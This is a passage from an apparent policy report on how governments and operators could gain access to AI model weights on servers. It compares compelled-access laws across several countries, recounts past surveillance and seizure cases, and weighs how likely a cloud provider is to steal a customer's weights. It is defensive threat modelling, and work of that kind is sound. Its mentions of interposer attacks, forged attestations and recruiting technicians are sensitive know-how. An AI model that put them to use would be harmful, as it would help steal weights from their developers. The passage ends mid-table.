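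The new rule helps a developer worried about other tenants only indirectly. It may reduce the number of Chinese companies that rent American chips in Johor or Singapore, but a company that brings its own Chinese chips could still rent the cage next to the developer's. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must now find out whether a data center's customers have Chinese owners. The data center will therefore have to collect much of the information that Shah and Feldman want American tenants to have, and a developer could ask for it before signing a lease.

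## Laws that can force an operator to give a state access

A spy agency may be able to reach a server in its own country by serving an order on the operator, without recruiting a technician or altering a shipment. The operator's staff then do the work and often have to keep quiet about it. Such orders can cover anything from a customer's billing address to access to the inside of a server, and people who warn about government access often don't distinguish between them.

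### Four kinds of power

A law that lets a state demand records can force an operator to hand over information about its customers, such as names, payments and connection times. These records might reveal which building a developer uses, but they don't contain model weights.

A power to demand stored data covers the customer's files themselves. If the developer encrypted its weights and kept the key elsewhere, the state gets a file it can't use.

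A power to demand technical help lets an agency make the operator alter its own systems, for example by changing its software, removing encryption it applied, or installing and maintaining equipment that the agency supplies. Under a power of entry, officers go into the building and do the work themselves.

Only laws that compel technical help or allow entry can give a state physical access to a server. For a state with a memory interposer, technical help is more useful, because an operator that runs the servers can also supply the administrator control that the TEE.fail attack requires.

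### What national security letters reach

A national security letter is a written demand that the FBI can send without a judge's approval. The version for communications companies, in section 2709 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, covers "subscriber information and toll billing records information, or electronic communication transactional records". Similar provisions cover bank and credit records. The FBI can forbid the recipient to disclose the letter if a senior official certifies that disclosure could cause harm. The recipient can challenge both the demand and the disclosure ban in court.

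People who write about confidential computing often say that these letters can compel much more. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* correctly describes them as demands for records, but says that someone with such a letter will "likely get everything" through the cloud company's lawyers. It also suggests that a letter could force Intel or AMD to disclose the keys that sign attestations, though it describes this part as speculative.

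Neither claim fits the statute. A signing key isn't a record of anyone's subscription or calls, and a company isn't acting as a communications provider when it sells processors. A letter also can't make a cloud company copy a customer's files, let alone open a server. The author counts more than 11,000 letters in 2023, which shows that demands for records are routine but doesn't show how often the government gets into a machine. His wider worry still stands, because other American laws reach further.

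The government normally needs a search warrant from a judge to get stored files. Many of these laws use the word "communication", which doesn't obviously include a file of weights. Weights that a developer uploads over a network seem to qualify under section 2702 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2010), which treats material as the contents of a communication if a cloud provider holds it for a customer and received it "by means of electronic transmission". If a court disagreed, an ordinary warrant to search for and copy information would still cover them. Since 2018, American providers have also had to produce customer data they hold abroad, so a developer doesn't escape a warrant by using an American company's site in Singapore.

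### Section 702 and access to equipment

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the American government demand technical help from companies to spy on foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence first write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. Once the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the certification, for up to a year, the government can direct companies to help without a separate court order for each target.

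A company that receives a directive must provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition" while keeping the operation secret. The statute does not list what assistance may involve, so it could include fitting a device. The company can ask the court to modify or cancel the directive and can appeal if it loses. If it refuses to comply, the government can ask the court to order compliance, and disobeying that order can be punished as contempt.

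Section 702 binds "electronic communication service providers", which include anyone who provides a remote computing service. Federal law defines that service as offering the public "computer storage or processing services" (text as published by Casemine). Amazon, Microsoft and Google were therefore covered long before 2024. A colocation landlord had a better argument that it was not covered, because it rents out floor space and power while its tenants do the storage and processing.

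Congress weakened that argument in April 2024. The definition of a provider in the U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States* now includes "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or could be used to transmit or store communications. It exempts hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. The same amendment added custodians to the people who count as providers themselves, a group that already included a provider's officers, employees and agents.

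On a plain reading, the statute covers almost everyone who works around a server, including the landlord, a repair contractor and the firm that supplies the guards, because they all have access to the equipment. One passage by the Congressional Research Service describes the new class as communication service providers with access to equipment, but the statute covers any service provider with that access, even one that carries no communications.

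### How narrowly Congress meant it

The senators who handled the bill say they meant the new definition to cover much less. The surveillance court ruled in 2022 that one company's service fell outside the old definition, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), printed in the Congressional Record, says Congress intends the new definition to apply "exclusively" to the type of service in that case, and that the number of companies involved is "extremely small". The Justice Department promised to give Congress a classified list of those companies and to report every six months on how it uses the definition.

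The published opinions do not disclose what the service is. More than 20 civil liberties groups believed the case involved data centers, and they urged the administration to declassify "the fact that the provision is intended to reach data centers". In their letter, quoted in EPIC's *Wired* (2024), they also warned that the wording could let the NSA compel almost any American business to assist. If the groups are right about the case, the committee's narrow reading does not protect data center owners, because they are the kind of provider the provision was written to cover.

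A committee's statement of intent also doesn't bind a later administration as a statute does. The Senate committee tried to write the limit into law. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified* gives the text of the proposal, under which the government could have directed the new class of providers only if they offered the type of service at issue in the court case. The government would have had to send each new directive to the court within seven days. Before collecting anything, it would also have had to describe "the type of equipment to be accessed, the nature of the access" and the help it wanted. The request for these details suggests that the senators expected some directives to involve hands-on work with hardware.

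The limit apparently never became law, so the title of that article is too optimistic. The House intelligence bill left it out, according to The Record's *No FISA fix in annual intelligence policy bill approved by House panel*. In April 2026, House member Biggs (2026) was still proposing, in *Amendment to H.R. 8035*, to limit the directives and let the wider definition lapse. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), a bill, would repeal the definition and put demands for technical help under the court's supervision, which suggests that the court does not already review such demands one by one.

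### After the April 2026 expiry date

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress first extended it to April 30 and then for another 45 days. The House voted on April 29 to renew it for three years, but on June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). Democrats had turned against renewal after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no demonstrated national security experience, as acting intelligence director. The law lapsed on June 12.

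Collection continued anyway because the surveillance court had approved a new certification in March, and the law allows collection until a certification expires. This one expires on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Companies that already have a directive are therefore still bound by it. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* says the government has long argued that an order stays valid until it expires, whatever happens to the statute.

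Telephone carriers had warned that they couldn't be expected to carry the legal liability if Section 702 lapsed, according to *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, CNN, 2026). In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that collection had not fallen substantially, but he wanted Congress to act soon so that internet companies wouldn't start refusing to cooperate. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

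The lapse matters most for companies the government had not approached before June. A large cloud company almost certainly already has a directive, which remains in force. A colocation landlord that receives its first directive during the lapse could argue that the government no longer has the authority to issue it. That would be a new question for the court, and the landlord would have to litigate it in secret.

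### Whether section 702 reaches model weights

An AI server counts as equipment that could transmit or store communications, so section 702 can bind the people who look after it. Whether the government may use section 702 to collect model weights depends on whose weights they are.

Section 702 forbids the government from targeting Americans anywhere in the world, or anyone in the United States. American corporations count as Americans, so the government can't lawfully use a section 702 directive to take weights from OpenAI or Anthropic.

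Foreign developers have no such protection. A Chinese or French developer that rents servers in Virginia is a foreign person abroad using an American provider. The government would still have to be seeking foreign intelligence information, and the surveillance court currently approves four categories: counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking. The weights of a private company's chatbot don't obviously fit any of them, although those of a model used by a foreign ministry or army might.

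Section 702 doesn't expressly limit the government to acquiring communications, but several of its restrictions assume that it is collecting messages with a sender and a recipient. Federal wiretap law defines an electronic communication as "any transfer of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data" by wire and similar means. Model weights being sent from one data center to another would meet that definition. It is less clear whether a file that has stayed in a GPU's memory since the server started would meet it, and no public ruling addresses the question.

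### American orders to enter a building

Another part of FISA covers secret physical searches, and it did not lapse. It defines a search as an intrusion intended to result in the "seizure, reproduction, inspection, or alteration of information, material, or property". Copying weights would be a reproduction of information and fitting an interposer would be an alteration of property, so whether this part of the law applies to them doesn't depend on whether weights are communications.

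The court's order can require a "landlord, custodian, or other specified person" to help and to keep the search secret. This is the clearest American authority for secretly entering a data center with the owner's cooperation. But the government must show a judge probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target owns, uses or possesses the property. The order therefore can't target an American developer that isn't a foreign power's agent. Police with an ordinary search warrant can also enter a data center and take servers, though the developer would usually find out.

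American law is therefore more protective of American developers than its reputation suggests. A French company that rents servers in Texas has less protection.

### Equipment interference in the United Kingdom

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an equipment interference warrant authorizes an agency to interfere with equipment to obtain communications, data about the equipment, or "any other information", which includes model weights. The warrant can cover "equipment in a particular location", such as one hall of a data center.

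A minister issues the warrant to an intelligence agency, and a judicial commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) must approve it, except in urgent cases. The warrant must be necessary to protect national security, to combat serious crime, or to protect the country's economic well-being where that also affects national security. The last ground is relevant to developers because a government could describe a foreign frontier model as affecting both the country's economic well-being and its national security.

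An operator that receives the warrant must take any reasonably practicable steps the agency specifies. The duty falls on telecommunications operators, which under the act include anyone who controls a telecommunications system in the United Kingdom and providers of services that help people create, manage or store communications. The act's definition of communication includes "data of any description", so a cloud company almost certainly qualifies. A landlord that supplies only the building, power and cooling might not, but its network room could make it an operator under the act.

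Ministers can also use a technical capability notice to require a company to stay able to help in advance of any request. The act lists "obligations relating to apparatus owned or operated by a relevant operator" among the possible requirements, which could include installing and maintaining equipment. Even with a notice in place, the agency still needs a warrant to take data.

The operator may not reveal a warrant, and unauthorized disclosure is a crime. It also needs the minister's permission to reveal a notice. It can ask the minister to review a notice, and the minister then takes advice from a technical board and a judicial commissioner. Since a 2024 amendment, the operator can't make changes during the review that would reduce its existing ability to help. Complaints go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can sit in secret.

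Under section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a British minister can authorize intelligence agencies to carry out "entry on or interference with property" that would otherwise be unlawful. Officers with such a warrant wouldn't need the operator's consent, but they would find it hard to work in a guarded server hall without the operator noticing.

### Australia's list of acts

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 lists the kinds of help that agencies may seek from communications providers. These include "installing, maintaining, testing or using software or equipment", removing electronic protection that the provider applied, helping with access to devices and facilities, and concealing that any of this has happened. The list would clearly cover installing a memory interposer.

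The law gives agencies three instruments:

- a technical assistance request, which the provider can decline
- a technical assistance notice, which compels help the provider can already give
- a technical capability notice, which compels it to build a new capability

The head of the domestic intelligence service or of a police force can issue an assistance notice. Only the attorney general can issue a capability notice, and the communications minister must approve it. No judge is involved in issuing either notice. An agency that would need a warrant to enter the building or collect the data still needs one when it has a notice. In intelligence cases, the attorney general also issues the warrant.

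The act covers almost any company that provides an electronic service to users in Australia, and many that make, install or maintain the equipment. Disclosing a notice without permission is punishable by up to five years in prison. A provider that objects to a capability notice can have a technical expert and a retired judge assess it, and can challenge its lawfulness in court.

Australia's best-known safeguard forbids notices that would make a provider build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection. The act defines this as a weakness that "affects a whole class of technology", but excludes one that an agency introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. A device installed in servers dedicated to one developer appears selective, so the safeguard may not apply. The operator would have a better argument if the same servers also handled conversations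 with the model's users, because the act bars even a selective weakness if it is likely to jeopardize the security of other people's information.

Under this Australian law, agencies can issue compulsory notices for law enforcement and national security, but they can only make voluntary requests for the sake of Australia's economic well-being. An agency that wanted a foreign model purely for its commercial value therefore couldn't compel an operator to help.

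### Germany's foreign intelligence law

Germany gives its foreign intelligence service, the BND, narrower powers over companies. Under the BND Act, as amended in 2021, firms that provide or help to provide telecommunications must enable the agency to monitor and record foreign traffic. This technical help can include giving the agency a copy of everything that crosses a cable. The agency's leadership orders the surveillance, and an independent council with judges checks its legality beforehand. The firm must keep the surveillance secret but can sue in the Federal Administrative Court.

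A data center that only runs AI models isn't a telecommunications firm in the ordinary sense, unless it also helps run someone else's network. The BND can collect weights that cross a German cable unless the developer encrypts them, but this law gives it no clear way to order a hosting company to open a server. Under the same law, the agency has no police powers. It may hack only computers that foreigners use abroad, which excludes a server in Frankfurt.

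A draft reform from the Chancellery, reported by German media in December 2025, could change this. It would let the BND secretly enter homes to install surveillance software, and hack foreign internet companies that refuse to hand over data. Neither power would let the BND enter server halls or force a company to help, but both would move it closer to the British model. Before placing weights in Germany, a developer should check whether the law in force allows the agency to enter business premises or interfere with servers inside the country.

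### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, the provision Western officials quote most, requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Under Article 14, intelligence agencies may ask organizations and citizens for the "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation.

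Lawyers disagree about how much power this gives the Chinese government. In 2018 the Chinese network equipment maker Huawei submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun to American regulators. The firm argued that Chinese law gave the government no authority to make Huawei plant backdoors or spying devices. It emphasized the phrase "in accordance with the law" and article 8, which requires intelligence agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organizations. The American legal scholar Donald Clarke replied in 2019 that the firm gave written limits too much weight, because Chinese courts don't enforce them against the security services. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, argued in 2024 that people read too much into the text of article 7, which matters less than the pressure the Communist Party can apply without it.

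Neither Clarke nor Daum thinks a Chinese company could safely refuse a request that the state insisted on. The legal dispute is mostly about whether article 7 is the reason. Zhong Lun's reading would matter a great deal if a Chinese company could take the security ministry to court and win.

The dispute matters little for a server inside China, because two less well-known articles deal with physical access. Under article 16, intelligence officers with approval and identification may enter restricted places, question people, and examine or collect "relevant files, materials or items". Under article 17, they may requisition vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings, and may set up workplaces and equipment there when necessary. Neither article is limited to communications, so both apply to model weights.

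Officials within the security system, not a court, approve the work. Anyone who obstructs it or leaks secrets about it faces up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. A company can report officers who exceed their powers, but the law has no procedure for contesting an order before complying.

Articles 7 and 14 matter more outside China, because Chinese officers have no power to enter a building in, for example, Singapore. Beijing can use them to pressure the Chinese tenants that Shah and Feldman worry about, but they don't give a tenant the right to enter a neighbor's cage, and the host country would treat such entry as a crime. If the landlord has Chinese links, Beijing would only have to persuade it to open the doors.

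### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE publishes much less of the relevant law. Human rights groups say that the 2003 statute on its State Security Apparatus never appeared in the official gazette, and that it gives the agency wide powers with little court oversight. A developer's lawyers can't reliably tell from the public record what the agency may demand from a data center, who must approve a demand, or how the operator could object.

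In ordinary criminal cases, the Public Prosecution can authorize a search without asking a judge. The 2021 data protection law protects people's privacy rather than companies' secrets, and it exempts personal data held by security and judicial authorities. Abu Dhabi and Dubai have financial free zones with their own commercial courts, modeled on English law, which can help in a dispute over a hosting contract. But federal criminal law also applies in the zones, so a contract signed there is no defense against a federal security order.

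A state may not need a law to get access if the operator answers to its national security adviser, as G42 does in the UAE. A developer with servers there depends more on the agreement between the UAE and the United States than on any local statute.

### Singapore

Singapore's laws are public and detailed, and they give the executive broad powers. Police who are investigating a serious offense may "access, inspect and check the operation of a computer" that they suspect contains evidence, and can require the people who run it to help. With the public prosecutor's authorization, they can also demand the means of decrypting data. They don't need a judge's approval for either.

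Section 23 of the Cybersecurity Act 2018 contains the broader power. A minister may "authorise or direct any person or organisation" to take the measures necessary to prevent or counter a threat to a computer, if there is a serious and imminent danger to essential services, national security or the economy. "Any person" would include a landlord, a cloud company or a repair contractor, and the measures could range from disconnecting a server to letting an official examine it. The act provides no separate appeal against such a direction, so an operator would have to ask the High Court for judicial review.

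Section 23 is meant for defending computers, and using it to copy an American company's model would go well beyond that purpose. It could still apply in an emergency if Singapore's government believed that a model running in the country was carrying out cyberattacks. Inspecting the servers would be a natural response. Because the section refers to computers, not communications, an order could cover a machine that holds only model weights.

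### The laws compared

For each country, the table lists the legal power that comes closest to giving the state access to the hardware. "Silence" means the law requires the operator to keep the order secret.

| Law | Who has to comply | Power | Who authorizes it | Silence | How the operator can object | Are weights covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, national security letters | Communications companies, banks, credit agencies | Records | FBI | If the FBI certifies harm | Court | No |
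| United States, section 702 (lapsed; existing orders run to March 2027) | Cloud companies and, since 2024, service providers with access to equipment | Technical help | Attorney general and intelligence director, under a yearly court approval | Yes | Surveillance court, then appeal | Not an American developer's; a foreign developer's in some cases |
| United States, FISA physical search | Landlords, custodians and others named in the order | Entry, with help | Surveillance court, for each target | Yes | Surveillance court | Yes, if a foreign power or its agent owns, uses or possesses the property |
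| United Kingdom, Investigatory Powers Act | Telecommunications operators, broadly defined | Technical help | Minister and judicial commissioner | Yes | Review of notices; tribunal | Yes |
| United Kingdom, Intelligence Services Act | Nobody has to help | Entry | Minister | Not applicable | Tribunal, if the operator finds out | Yes |
| Australia, Assistance and Access Act | Most electronic services with Australian users, and many equipment firms | Technical help; entry needs a warrant | Agency head or attorney general | Yes | Expert assessment of capability notices; court | Probably, for security or serious crime |
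| Germany, BND Act as amended in 2021 | Telecommunications firms | Technical help with network traffic | BND leadership, with a prior check by an independent council | Yes | Federal Administrative Court | Only in transit |
| China, National Intelligence Law | Every organization and citizen | Technical help and entry | Security agencies | Yes | Report misconduct; no way to contest an order first | Yes |
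| United Arab Emirates, state security law | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Singapore, Cybersecurity Act | Any person or organization | Technical help; entry possible | Minister | Depends on other secrecy laws | Judicial review | Yes, in a cyber emergency |

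## Compelled access in practice and the legal protections against it

States have repeatedly used their power over operators to copy network traffic or take equipment. The publicly known cases show how operators respond when a government demands access and how long their customers take to find out, but none involves taking model weights from a running AI server.

### The locked room at AT&T

By 2003, AT&T had a locked room, 641A, on the sixth floor of a building in San Francisco. Mark Klein, a technician, worked one floor up, where AT&T's main fiber-optic cables connected to the wider internet. According to Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026), those cables also ran down to 641A, which only employees with NSA clearance could enter. Optical splitters sent a copy of the traffic into the room while the original continued to its destination,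 so customers noticed nothing.

Klein said AT&T built the room after a visit from an NSA agent, according to Government Executive's *Telecom giant pulled into domestic eavesdropping controversy* (2006). The splitters also covered AT&T's links to other networks, so they could capture the traffic of people who weren't AT&T customers. President Bush had authorized the NSA's surveillance program, but no court had approved it.

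Klein had no clearance, but he worked out the room's purpose from the wiring. His statement, published as *Whistle-Blower's Evidence, Uncut*, included excerpts from three internal AT&T documents dated December 2002 and January 2003. In January 2006, after he retired, he took his evidence to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility*, which summarizes testimony from Klein and a former government adviser, describes the equipment as well suited to capturing and analyzing large volumes of data. Neither man could show how the NSA used the equipment.

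AT&T's customers sued the company, but Congress gave cooperating phone companies retroactive immunity in 2008, and a judge dismissed the case the next year. A separate suit against the government failed in 2019, largely because the evidence was secret. Glaze's argument that one whistleblower could destroy a cloud company's business therefore looks weaker when the company is helping its own government. AT&T suffered little lasting harm even though its whistleblower had documents. A cloud company might lose more, since a few large customers provide much of its revenue and could leave.

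### DE-CIX and the German courts

DE-CIX, an internet exchange in Frankfurt, connects the networks of many companies. In August 2016, Germany's interior ministry renewed orders that let the BND, the country's foreign intelligence service, monitor international traffic there, and it ordered DE-CIX to help. These orders were based on the G10 Act, which covers communications between Germany and other countries.

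The Federal Administrative Court's judgment in DE-CIX's case, *Verpflichtung eines Telekommunikationsunternehmens zur Mitwirkung an Maßnahmen der strategischen Fernmeldeüberwachung* (2018), describes how the copying worked. The BND emailed DE-CIX lists of the connections it wanted. For some, DE-CIX configured its own switch to duplicate the traffic and send it to a connection the BND rented. For others, a customer's fiber was cut into and a splitter inserted. Both methods delivered the copies to a BND data center.

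DE-CIX had doubted the orders since 2009. It also had an opinion from Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of Germany's constitutional court, that they were unlawful as a whole, according to slides from the 35C3 hacker conference talk *G10, BND-Gesetz und der effektive Schutz vor Grundrechten*. DE-CIX sued in September 2016, arguing among other things that the BND was also capturing purely domestic communications.

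The court dismissed the case in May 2018. It ruled that DE-CIX could contest the order to help but not the surveillance order behind it, because the secrecy of telecommunications protects the people who communicate, not the company that carries their messages. Customers could sue over the surveillance, but they would have had to show that it affected them, and they were unlikely to know enough to do so.

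German rules also let the government require an operator to accept the BND's sealed devices on its premises. The Federal Administrative Court noted that DE-CIX had no such duty, because its traffic could go straight to the BND. It said the government may impose this more intrusive duty only when the surveillance requires it. The devices would sort network traffic, which is very different from reading a server's memory, but the rule shows that a democratic state has planned for its intelligence service to keep equipment in a company's building.

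### The American provider that won

The dispute that led Congress to widen section 702 in 2024 began when an unnamed company objected to a directive. According to Haska (2024), the surveillance court modified the directive, and the appeals court upheld the change and pointed out that Congress could update the law. The government released both opinions in August 2023 but redacted what the surveillance court had changed.

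People told the New York Times that the service was a data center, according to NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*. The judges reportedly reasoned that a data center doesn't itself let its users send or receive messages. If the report is right, this is the most relevant case for a colocation landlord. But the public still doesn't know whether the government wanted the company to copy traffic, hand over files or let someone install a device.

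Lawyers at ZwillGen thought an earlier draft of the new definition covered colocation providers, landlords and possibly cleaning contractors. The final law exempts none of them. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, told Congress in January 2026 that the government could now compel help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organizations (Goitein (2026)).

### Whole racks in Virginia

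In June 2011, FBI agents raided a data center in Reston, Virginia, where the Swiss hosting company DigitalOne rented space. DigitalOne's chief executive told the New York Times that the agents were interested in one customer but took three racks of servers used by dozens of customers. Websites with no known connection to the investigation went offline. The bookmarking service Instapaper lost a server that held a nearly complete copy of its database.

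The agents presumably had a search warrant, though DigitalOne didn't know why they had taken so much. DigitalOne had no employees on site, and the landlord didn't tell it about the raid until hours after it began. The websites' owners noticed within hours, so the raid was hardly secret, and an AI developer would also notice if racks disappeared. But the agents would then have any copy of the weights on the servers' drives, and the developer would be relying on having encrypted it.

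### Apple's iCloud in Guizhou

China's rules affected who runs Apple's servers even without a demand for access. Apple said that new laws required a Chinese company to operate cloud services for Chinese users and to store the data in China. In February 2018, it transferred mainland users' iCloud operations to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. It also began storing the encryption keys for those accounts in China. Previously, Chinese authorities had to go through the American legal system to get the data.

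In 2021 the New York Times reported, partly from internal Apple documents, that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers. Apple had abandoned the key-storage devices it used elsewhere because China would not approve them. Apple said it still controlled the keys and had never compromised its users' security. The newspaper found no proof that the Chinese government had read anyone's data, but security experts told it that Apple would find it nearly impossible to stop the government from doing so.

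Apple's terms name the Guizhou company as the service provider, so Chinese authorities can demand data from it instead of from Apple. American law restricts what an American company like Apple may give a foreign government. A developer that wanted to sell a frontier model from servers in a country like China might face the same conditions, and would then have to accept a state-owned operator before moving any weights there.

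### What the cases have in common

In all five cases, the state dealt with companies that already controlled the building or the equipment, so nobody had to evade the building's security. Their customers usually found out late. Klein's evidence became public about three years after AT&T installed the splitters, and the details of the Guizhou arrangement came out three years after it began. Only the FBI's raid was obvious immediately, because the FBI took the equipment.

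These cases are weaker evidence about the theft of model weights. A splitter copies whatever passes through a cable, without requiring administrator control or an open server. If a developer encrypts its weights before they leave its servers, a splitter or a seized drive gives the state only ciphertext. To take weights from a running server, a state would need either a harder attack, such as TEE.fail, or the help of an operator with full access to the machine's software. The cases make it more plausible that an operator would cooperate, but they don't show that such an attack would work.

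### Going to court

An operator has a real chance of winning in court if the law is unclear. The American provider won twice, but Congress then changed the law. Operators also have little time to resist while a case is pending. Companies that refuse a section 702 directive risk fines of $250,000 a day, and the surveillance court has 30 days to decide a challenge, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

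German courts have been much slower. At their pace, a frontier model would be obsolete long before its developer won a case. After its defeat, DE-CIX took its case to the Federal Constitutional Court (DE-CIX, 2018), where it was still pending in May 2020 (DE-CIX, 2020). Other people had filed complaints in 2016 against the BND's power to monitor international traffic for cyberattacks. In its *Order of 8 October 2024* (2024), the court described the reach of that power as exceptional and found the power partly unconstitutional, but let it stay in force until December 31, 2026 at the latest.

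Courts offer even less protection if the state acts without an order. AT&T cooperated with the state, and its customers couldn't get the evidence they needed. If a state ignores a ruling from its own courts, the developer has nobody else in that country to appeal to.

### Publishing orders

Governments and companies publish surveillance statistics, but these are more useful to voters than to a developer. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the American government estimates Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025. The government doesn't disclose which companies received directives, or whether any had to give access to hardware.

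Some companies use a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret orders, which they stop publishing if they receive one. This is useless for a large cloud company that routinely receives such orders. An operator could make a narrower statement, such as that it has never attached a government's device to a particular customer's servers. But a court might treat stopping the statement as an illegal disclosure, and a dishonest operator could keep publishing it.

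Publicity can still defeat an order. In early 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users and challenged the order, and the US government objected. In August, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, although the press reported a narrower order that autumn. The original order became public through a leak, and a developer can't count on an order about its servers leaking too.

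### A foreign owner

A foreign operator may be less willing than a local one to help the host state, and its own government may support its refusal. But the host state's laws bind the people in the building, whoever owns the company. The FBI took DigitalOne's racks in Virginia even though the company was Swiss. The host state could also send a secret order to the landlord or a local subsidiary, forbidding either to tell the foreign parent company.

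If the host state openly seized the site, the owner could seek compensation under an investment treaty, if its country has one with the host. Arbitration takes years, and an award could pay for the building and the chips but wouldn't get the weights back.

If a data center has a foreign owner, the developer would have to trust the owner's home government as well as the host country's. An Emirati company that runs a data center in France has to obey French law on the site and may also face pressure from Abu Dhabi.

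### Keys in another country

If the key is kept abroad, the host state can't obtain it with an order to the operator. But the developer has to send the key to a server in the host country before the model can run there. A state that controls the operator can try to obtain the key at that point with a forged attestation.

An operator may have to provide data that it has chosen not to hold. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaint against the obligation to share IP address data* (2019) concerns an email provider that deliberately didn't log its customers' IP addresses. The court ruled that investigators could still require the provider to supply them. The addresses did reach the provider's equipment, unlike a key that stays abroad. But the ruling suggests that a cloud company couldn't refuse to collect data passing through its machines just because it had designed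 its systems not to.

A developer that keeps the key abroad can refuse to send it to any more servers in the host country if it suspects tampering or the host breaks an agreement. It can't do anything about weights that the state has already copied, and it can refuse only after it learns of the problem.

Spreading servers across several countries doesn't help if each one holds all the weights. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests splitting confidential data among operators with multi-party computation, which lets several machines compute a result without any of them seeing all the data. This requires much more network traffic and is slower, which probably rules it out for a frontier model with millions of users.

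### Data embassies

Estonia has the best-known legal protection for servers abroad. It worried that an invasion or cyberattack could destroy its government records, so in 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important databases in a data center there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the site without permission, and the equipment and data are immune from search and seizure. These protections are based on the rules for embassies.

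Legal protection does not always make it safe to use local contractors, as the United States found when it built a new embassy in Moscow. International law forbade the Soviet Union to enter the embassy without permission, but Soviet workers hid listening devices in the structure, and Soviet agents planted others in typewriters that the Americans used there. The United States stopped work on the building in 1985 and eventually rebuilt the top floors with its own workers and materials.

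Iran openly broke the rules protecting embassies in 1979, when its government endorsed the students' occupation of the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages, but Iran held them until January 1981. The occupiers also pieced together shredded documents and published them. A court order couldn't have made those documents secret again, and the same would be true of copied model weights.

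Luxembourg has strong reasons to keep its word to Estonia. Both countries belong to the European Union and NATO, and Luxembourg earns much of its income from foreigners who trust it with their money. It also has little use for Estonia's land register, while a frontier model would tempt almost any host more.

### Gulf proposals for AI data centers

Several Gulf states want to attract foreign data with similar promises. A 2018 decree in Bahrain applies the law of a foreign customer's home country to the data that customer stores in Bahraini data centers. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of protected site. One is for foreign governments' own use and resembles Estonia's data embassy. The other two would let companies run data centers or store customers' data under another country's law. Officials and companies in the UAE have also promoted the idea.

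The Gulf versions would protect an AI developer's data, whereas Estonia's agreement protects a state's own data. A private company has no diplomatic status, so it could get this protection only through a law like the Saudi draft or an agreement that its home government signs. An agreement between governments is stronger because the host can repeal its own law, while breaching an agreement would give the other government grounds to retaliate.

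Neither kind of protection determines who repairs the servers. This matters more for a large AI campus, which needs repairs every day, than for Estonia's data embassy, which is a modest backup site. If local technicians do the work, the host state could recruit one of them without sending an official into the building. To get the full benefit of an agreement, the developer or its cloud company would have to bring in its own technicians and inspect the hardware after it cleared customs, so the agreement would need to cover visas and shipments as well as the building.

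The threat of losing American chips would give the host a strong reason to avoid an open seizure. It would be less effective against secret copying, since the United States would first have to detect it. The threat would also weaken over time, because a host with a stolen model and enough chips to run it would lose less if shipments stopped.

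## Whether an attacker would choose the physical route

A cloud company, like a state, has less to fear from retaliation if nobody is likely to notice the theft. Defenders of guarded data centers argue that the company would still lose far more than it could gain by stealing from a customer. Anyone who wants a model also has several easier ways to get one than opening a server.

### What a cloud company would gain and lose

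During his dispute with Anthropic in November 2025, Habryka estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had a team capable of taking a competitor's weights from its own data centers. He put the chance that one of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. So he saw willingness as a bigger obstacle than skill. He didn't explain how he reached either number.

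If the yearly chance stayed at 6 percent, the chance of at least one attempt in five years would be 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27 percent. No attempt has become public in the year since, but that is weak evidence either way, because Habryka expected none and a successful thief would keep quiet.

His example of a profitable theft depends on four quantities. On money alone, theft pays if

s × g > q × L,

where s is the share of the company's value that depends on having the best model, g is how much theft raises the chance of having it, q is the chance of getting caught, and L is the share of the company's value that exposure would destroy. Habryka set s at 30 percent, g at 10 percentage points and q at 10 percent. The table changes one of his numbers at a time.

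| Assumption | Expected gain, as a share of the company's value | Theft pays unless exposure costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Habryka's numbers | 3% | 30% |
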